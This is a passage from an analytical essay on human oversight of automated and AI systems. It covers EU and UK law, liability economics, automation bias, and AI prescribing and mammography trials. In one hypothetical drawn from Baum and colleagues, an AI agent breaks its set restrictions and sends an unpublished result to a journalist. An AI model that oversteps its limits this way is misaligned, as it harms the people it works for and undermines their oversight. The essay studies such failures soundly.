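Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has a more basic objection. In a 2022 article, "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms", he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. He argues that the policies do more harm than good, because an agency can win acceptance for a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before public review.

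Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it requires oversight in addition to other safeguards. High-risk systems must also meet requirements such as accuracy and risk management, and oversight under Article 14 is particularly for risks that persist despite these. Defenders can also answer that Green's evidence counts only against bad oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They accept much of Green's diagnosis, and warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

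Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a third answer for agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that people should set rules and limits before an agent acts, specify when it must ask for help, and revise the rules after inspecting the results. They say this arguably satisfies Article 14. Laux co-wrote both papers and the one on automation bias, so these replies come from overlapping groups of researchers.

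The first answer is sound but incomplete, because Green's concern is partly political. The promise of a human check may win support for a system whatever else the law requires. The second answer depends on enforcement. Article 14 will meet much of Green's objection if regulators ask companies how many errors their overseers catch, but his criticism will apply to the AI Act as well if regulators accept a training certificate and a stop button as sufficient.

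### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors the car or the road with a view to intervening immediately. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". This person must be licensed and fit to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts, but cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The company responsible for the feature, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour and can be fined or lose its authorisation.

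The car can end the immunity by issuing a transition demand, an instruction to take control within a set period. The user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to respond, and the car must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. A user who ignores the demand becomes responsible for the driving when the period ends. UN rules for automated lane-keeping normally allow at least ten seconds, during which a car at 70 mph covers more than 300 metres.

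The act follows a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend legal reforms. The Commissions relied on research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to perform it. They concluded that a car isn't self-driving if its safety depends on such monitoring, and that the law shouldn't punish people for failing at it. A demand to take over is different because the user has to notice an alarm instead of a hazard. The Commissions also declined to require users to respond to events such as a burst tyre if the car had made no demand.

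Users will still need time to take over, but the maker has to provide that time and a safe fallback. By contrast, the maker of a Level 2 system can leave the driver to notice the hazard and react in the time left.

### Below the threshold

If a car needs a person to watch the road, the British act gives that person no immunity. A motorist using Ford's BlueCruise, which has allowed hands-free driving on some British motorways since 2023, is still the driver for all legal purposes. The Law Commissions' reasoning about passive monitoring seems to apply to this motorist too, perhaps more strongly, because the car does almost all the driving but still depends on the motorist's attention.

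The sharp line has good reasons behind it. Drivers who knew they were immune would have less reason to pay attention, and a car below the threshold requires their attention. A halfway status would also tempt makers to sell cars that are nearly safe enough. But the line is harsh on drivers whose cars fall just short of the threshold. As a driver-assistance system improves, its driver will probably supervise it less well, yet remains fully responsible until the government authorises the system as self-driving.

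Parliament created two marketing offences to reduce the confusion. A business commits the first if it promotes an unauthorised car using terms that ministers have reserved for authorised ones, and the second if it misleads users about whether a car can safely drive itself without monitoring. If ministers reserve "self-driving", Tesla would find it hard to sell a system called Full Self-Driving in Britain, even with "Supervised" in brackets.

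Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government moved pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services forward to spring 2026, but kept its target of implementing the whole act in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it was still asking for evidence on the detailed rules. If the timetable holds, private motorists will not be able to get a car that makes them users-in-charge until at least the second half of 2027.

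### One lapse, three sets of rules

Suppose Anna's car has driven itself without error on a motorway for an hour when it fails to recognise a stopped van. The car gives no alarm. Anna is facing the road, but her mind has wandered and she brakes two seconds too late. The crash injures her and the van's driver.

| Anna's car | Her responsibility for the driving | Claim by the van's driver | Her own claim |
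|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, under the EU directive | Depends on national law | Against the maker for the full loss, if the car was defective | Against the maker, less a reduction for any negligence |
| Driver assistance in Britain | She could face prosecution for careless driving | Against Anna, whose insurer would pay, or the maker if the car was defective | Against the maker if the car was defective, less a reduction for any negligence |
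| Authorised self-driving car in Britain, once the act is in force | Immune, because the car made no transition demand | Against the car's insurer | Against the car's insurer |

The last row relies on an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under the Act, the insurer pays first when a self-driving car causes an accident, and it can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, possibly the maker.

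Under the EU directive, the hardest question would be whether the car was defective. The maker would say that the car's failure to detect the van was a known limitation described in the manual. Anna would answer that a car that can't detect stopped vans needs some protection against foreseeable lapses, such as a limit on its speed. Suppose the court agrees with her but finds her 40% at fault. If her loss is €200,000 and the van driver's is €500,000, the maker owes Anna €120,000 and the van driver the full €500,000, or €620,000 in total. If it owed each of them only its 60% share, the total would be €420,000. The maker could try to recover the €200,000 difference from Anna or her insurer, but the van driver wouldn't have to wait for it to do so.

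The AI Act wouldn't apply to Anna's car, but it would apply to a similar lapse in a control room. For example, an employee monitoring an AI safety system on an electricity network might, after the system has worked correctly for an hour, miss a bad command that injures a repair worker. If this happened after December 2, 2027, the provider would have to show that its design let a person oversee the system effectively, and the employer would have to show that it had given the employee proper support. An employer that scheduled two-hour watches without a break would be in a weak position, given how ten-minute breaks helped the trainees at Fort Bliss. But neither article specifies how long a watch may last, and a company could comply with both and still have an employee who missed the command.

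The AI Act's oversight rules don't themselves entitle the repair worker to compensation, but they could help with a claim. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A provider whose only response to Article 14 of the AI Act was a notice about automation bias might therefore have to prove that its product was safe.

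## Which oversight duties users can carry

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but gives no test of whether a person can do what a company asks. One possible test is whether the person can complete every step needed to stop an error from causing harm. They have to be paying attention, see that something is wrong, know what to do, have the power to do it and finish in time. If these five steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of their separate chances, so someone who manages each step 90% of the time prevents the harm only 59% of the time. Doing one step well can't make up for doing another badly, so a patient who can recognise only one medical error in five will miss the other four, however carefully they read.

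### Six conditions

A maker can reasonably expect a person to perform an oversight duty if it meets these conditions:

- The person can recognise the error when it happens.
- The person has enough time to respond before it does harm.
- The task is bounded, so the person can finish it, or hand it over, before their attention fails.
- The person knows how the system tends to fail and what a good result looks like.
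- The person has the authority and the means to stop or correct the system.
- The person finds out afterwards which errors they caught and which they missed.

Feedback on missed errors doesn't correct those errors, but without it, neither the people supervising nor anyone else can tell that the supervision is poor.

One person can have some duties that meet the conditions and others that don't. The conditions are also matters of degree. Catching 60% of errors may be good enough when they are typing mistakes, but not when they endanger pedestrians.

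### How the conditions compare with published frameworks

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that oversight is effective if and only if overseers can change what happens (causal power), understand the situation (epistemic access), can act deliberately and keep their attention on the task (self-control), and want to do the job (fitting intentions). Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer is able to act and that the action is feasible in the circumstances.

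| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable error | Epistemic access | Available information, detection | Experiments in which people accepted wrong answers they couldn't judge |
| Enough time | Implied by causal power | Part of available information and feasibility | Crash timings and drivers' response times |
| Bounded task | Partly covered by self-control | A challenge, not a precondition | Vigilance experiments since Mackworth |
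| Knowledge | Epistemic access | Interpretation, ability to act | Mixed, since trained physicians still followed wrong advice |
| Authority and means | Causal power | Ability to act, feasibility | Mostly reasoning |
| Feedback | Not a separate condition | An aid to interpretation | Mackworth's experiments with feedback |

The six conditions do not include fitting intentions, because it is fair to blame a person who could easily do a job and chooses not to. An unwilling overseer is still ineffective, as Sterz and colleagues point out.

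The frameworks rest largely on judgement. Sterz and colleagues argue from the meaning of effective oversight, and concede that words such as "sufficient" leave a lot vague. Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a seminar of specialists in Germany in 2025, then tried out a template based on it in four areas: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring exercise was useful in revealing that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, but the team did not measure whether overseers caught more errors in any of the four cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and on theories of what makes work motivating, and describes its advice as consistent with the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. The psychologist Markus Langer co-wrote all three papers, so their agreement is not independent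 confirmation.

Experiments and crash records support parts of these lists well. They show that time, attention and the ability to recognise an error matter, but not how much of each is enough. That depends on how many missed errors are acceptable, which someone still has to decide.

### The moral crumple zone

People may be blamed for failing at a duty they couldn't perform. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

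One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of how much cooling water was left, so they inferred it from the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

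Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The crew had full authority to fly the plane and more than four minutes to act, far longer than most drivers get. But the feedback was misleading. At very steep angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

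Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the Three Mile Island accident worse and that automation has made flying much safer. She writes about public blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see that it had malfunctioned, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

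The idea is persuasive, but it needs a way to tell misplaced blame from deserved blame, which the six conditions help provide. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information about the state of the plant, and the Air France crew got feedback that discouraged the right response. The Uber operator in Tempe, whom Elish also discusses, is a mixed case. She was likely to fail at watching an uneventful road by herself, but she could be expected to stay off her phone.

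### How a choice makes people feel responsible

Elish worries that people who think an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. An experiment with a simulated delivery drone suggests that a designer can make people feel at fault quite easily.

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people each watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. After 30 seconds, a sound announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could select any of the six. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out the unsafe actions and left four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had one to judge. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on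 a seven-point scale.

The paper reports a test statistic, *H*, for each difference between the groups. Dividing *H* by the number of participants minus one gives a rough measure of the share of variation in people's ranked scores that is associated with the number of options they had.

| Measure | *H* | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Having caused the crash, or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% |
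| Understanding or foreseeing the crash | 18.56 | 7% |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |
| Correct decisions in the first nine videos | 128.88 | 47% |

People with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly either, so people with one option did not shift responsibility to the company that built the system. They also made better decisions, as expected, given that the AI always left the right option available. Surprisingly, cutting the options from six to two produced no detectable improvement.

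Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove unsafe options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The last video also supports a less comfortable reading, because people who had at least two options felt more responsible for the crash than people who had one, even though no choice could have prevented it. They had no way of knowing this. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", and coding agents' approval prompts could become pseudo-choices for users who don't understand the commands.

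The participants were presumably not drone experts, nothing real was at stake, and feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat an overseer's acceptance of blame as evidence that they had control.

### The case for giving users duties

Users control some things that makers can't. Only the driver knows how tired they are before switching on driver assistance on a foggy night, and the law has some reason to make that decision costly. The economist Steven Shavell explains why in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*. If people pay only for accidents they cause carelessly, a careful person will keep doing a risky activity until they get no more benefit from it, ignoring the losses that even careful use imposes on others. Suppose that using the system in fog saves the driver effort worth $3 and adds $5 to other people's expected losses.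 A driver who owes nothing for crashes that happen despite careful supervision will switch it on, but one who has to pay for every crash will not.

Shavell's reasoning also applies to makers. A carmaker decides how many cars to sell and on which roads its system will run. If it is liable only for careless design, it can ignore some of the losses.

Liability also deters carelessness. Harvard's *Law and Economics*, an introduction to the subject, reports that many economists see accident law as a way to minimise the combined cost of injuries and precautions. People who don't have to pay for the injuries they cause others may skip worthwhile precautions. Deterrence is a strong argument for duties that depend on a decision, such as putting down a phone or opening a source before acting on it. It is a weaker argument for holding users liable for lapses of attention, though the threat of having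 to pay might persuade a tired driver to take a break or switch the system off.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a more general principle with Jon Hirschoff in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). Under Learned Hand's formula, a judge must decide whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court instead asks who was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", pays for the accident and so has a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing the next one.

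Whether the user or the maker is the cheaper avoider depends on the loss. Suppose an AI agent tidies its owner's files. The owner could spend a minute keeping it away from irreplaceable photographs, which costs about 33 cents at $20 an hour. If the maker could make every deletion reversible for 10 cents per user, it would be the cheaper avoider, and it wouldn't have to rely on people remembering. But if the agent might send a confidential report to the wrong client, an undo button doesn't help much, and only the owner knows which clients may see the report. The owner can prevent that loss more cheaply, provided the agent offers a simple way to restrict who receives what.

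Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would give users of agents heavier duties. He considers crimes that an agent commits by hiring people who don't know what they are part of, and proposes that users should be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, while developers answer for systemic ones. This would stop users from escaping liability by blaming an agent they set running. But it is common knowledge that agents make mistakes, so a court that read the rule broadly could convict people for errors they could not have foreseen. Strict liability is easier to defend when it only requires paying compensation, because people can insure against that.

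### Who should hold which duty

The table applies the six conditions to five people who supervise AI. "With support" means a person can perform the duty if someone else provides the help named in the last column. The verdicts are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and better products could change some of them.

| Person and duty | Condition that matters most | Verdict | Who holds the remainder |
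|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver: stay off the phone and don't drive when exhausted | Bounded, and the driver can comply before setting off | Assignable | The maker, for foreseeable lapses |
| Level 2 driver: keep looking at the road | Feedback | With support | The maker, through gaze monitoring and limits on use |
| Level 2 driver: catch every sudden failure | Time and attention | Not assignable | The maker |
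| Lawyer: check that every cited case exists and supports the argument | Meets all six | Assignable | The law firm, which must allow time for it |
| Patient: ask a professional before changing a medicine | Knowledge of when it matters | With support | The maker, by flagging dangerous questions specifically |
| Patient: spot a plausible error in medical advice | Recognising the error | Not assignable | The maker, or the clinic that offers the chatbot |
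| Radiologist: examine a scan and decide | Recognising the AI's errors | With support | The hospital, through workload and second readings |
| Radiologist: notice that the AI is getting worse over many months | Feedback | Not assignable to one reader | The hospital and the maker |
| Agent's owner: decide what the agent may read, spend and send | Knowledge of the settings | With support | The maker, through clear settings and safe defaults |
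| Agent's owner: approve a few consequential plans | Recognising the error | With support | The maker, through readable plans and a way to undo them |
| Agent's owner: catch a bad command in a long stream | Time and attention | Not assignable | The maker |

A duty can be worth attempting even if it isn't assignable. Drivers should try to catch sudden failures, and many will succeed. Calling this duty unassignable means only that a maker deciding whether the product is safe shouldn't count on drivers to succeed, and that a court shouldn't treat one missed failure as proof of carelessness.

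Patients are the most debatable case. Someone with a long-standing illness may know more about it than many doctors do, and people with no access to a doctor may be better off with unchecked advice than with none. These are good reasons to offer the chatbot, but they don't make an ordinary reader any more likely to notice a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which overseeing agents by rules set in advance can fail, which helps in dividing responsibility. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If it sends an unpublished result to a journalist, the leader may never have set a rule about confidentiality, the system may have turned the rule into the wrong restrictions, the agent may have broken correct restrictions, or the leader may have failed to inspect earlier logs that showed the problem.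 It seems fair to hold the leader responsible for a missing rule, or for an unread log if it was short enough to read, and the maker responsible for restrictions that were wrong or that the agent broke. Baum and colleagues would also have the leader answer for the agent's conduct regardless of fault, because the leader had the chance to take precautions. That is reasonable if answering means explaining what happened and putting it right, but it doesn't follow that the leader should pay for everything.

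### Radiologists in Sweden

A Swedish trial tested a design in which people kept a task they could finish. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software sorted the mammograms for reading by either one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

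| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that emerged between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, the share of cancers that screening missed was about a quarter lower, false alarms did not increase, and radiologists had less reading to do. The rate of cancers found between screenings was also lower, but that difference could be due to chance. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that range is just within the 20% margin the researchers had set for calling AI-supported screening no worse.

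This arrangement meets most of the six conditions. A mammogram doesn't change while someone looks at it, the reader is an expert who can overrule the software, and the task ends with a decision. The screening programme also gets feedback, though slowly, from cancers that emerge later. Second readers are scarce, and they are assigned to the cases the AI selects.

The trial compared two ways of working, so it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI. In the 2023 mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. Both results can hold because the experiment deliberately included many wrong suggestions. If errors are much rarer in practice, radiologists can follow some bad suggestions and still find more cancers overall. A hospital can therefore justify the system by its total results without claiming that radiologists reliably catch its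 errors.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a design that gradually phases out human review of individual cases. In October 2026 the state approved a system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It covers only adults and treatments for the skin, and excludes severe acne. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

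| Stage | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Second stage, covering 500 patients | Review prescriptions every day after the AI has issued them |
| Third stage | Review a sample every week |

Much of the safety comes from limits on what the AI is allowed to do. A wrong acne cream will usually cause a rash or do nothing, and a patient can notice either and stop using it. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards is therefore much more defensible here than for a drug that can kill with one dose. The patient's duties are also modest, since nobody expects the patient to check the AI's diagnosis.

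The early stages can reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so physicians might expect to disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. If one patient in 1,000 would receive a seriously wrong prescription, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 patients would include no such case, and a 61% chance that the first 500 would include none. A clean record at that point would therefore be weak evidence about serious, rare mistakes. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the stages by numbers of patients rather than by an error rate that the system has to beat, which would be a better reason to loosen the review.

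The weekly sample also serves a different purpose from the original approvals. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can correct a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system. A physician who reads 20 prescriptions a week has an 18% chance of seeing at least one error if 1% are wrong, and a 64% chance if 5% are. The sample can reveal that the AI has become much worse, but it won't protect most patients who get a bad prescription.

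Utah had already tried this approach with a riskier task. Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression, with physicians reviewing its output for the first 250 patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is a fair description, but continuous review isn't always better. A physician who approves hundreds of correct prescriptions in a row may stop reading them properly, and their approval then gives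 the patient little protection.

It is less clear who pays if the AI is wrong. A doctor normally answers for a prescription they sign. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI takes on the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. That is a sensible way to cover the remaining risk, and at least no one has shifted that risk to patients by telling them to double-check the AI.

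### What a maker could show

A maker that relies on a supervision warning could test whether people follow it. A carmaker, for example, would recruit ordinary owners, including older ones, let them use the system for a few months, and then stage a failure without notice in a simulator or on a closed track. Each driver should face only one failure, because people watch more closely after a surprise. The carmaker would record how many drivers responded in time and how many took over when nothing was wrong.

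The required detection rate follows from the earlier crash inequality. With *e* dangerous errors by the system and *h* crashes by an unaided driver per million miles, the share of errors that the driver catches, *c*, must satisfy

*c* > 1 − *h*/*e*.

With the earlier made-up figures of *h* = 2 and *e* = 10, drivers must catch more than 80% of failures. If 18 of 20 drivers catch the staged failure, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%, so the maker can't tell whether drivers catch enough. If 90 of 100 catch it, the true rate is plausibly between about 83% and 94%, and the maker has good evidence that the car and its driver are safe enough together, at least for failures like the one it staged.

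Such a test can show that the *warning* works only if the maker also tests a second group that doesn't get it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 85% to 90%, the maker would need nearly 700 drivers in each group. This is expensive, but a company that sells hundreds of thousands of cars can afford it. Testing a chatbot's notice or an agent's prompt on that many people costs far less. For a chatbot, the maker should count both how often users reject wrong answers and how often they accept right ones, since a notice that makes people distrust everything would otherwise look like a success.

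Makers have a reason not to run these tests. If a test shows that a warning doesn't work, the result is evidence that the company knew, and a court could hold that against it, as Judge Bloom did with the safety recommendation that Tesla left unanswered. Without the test, the company can plead ignorance. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring the test before a maker may rely on users' supervision in its safety case, and by publishing the result.
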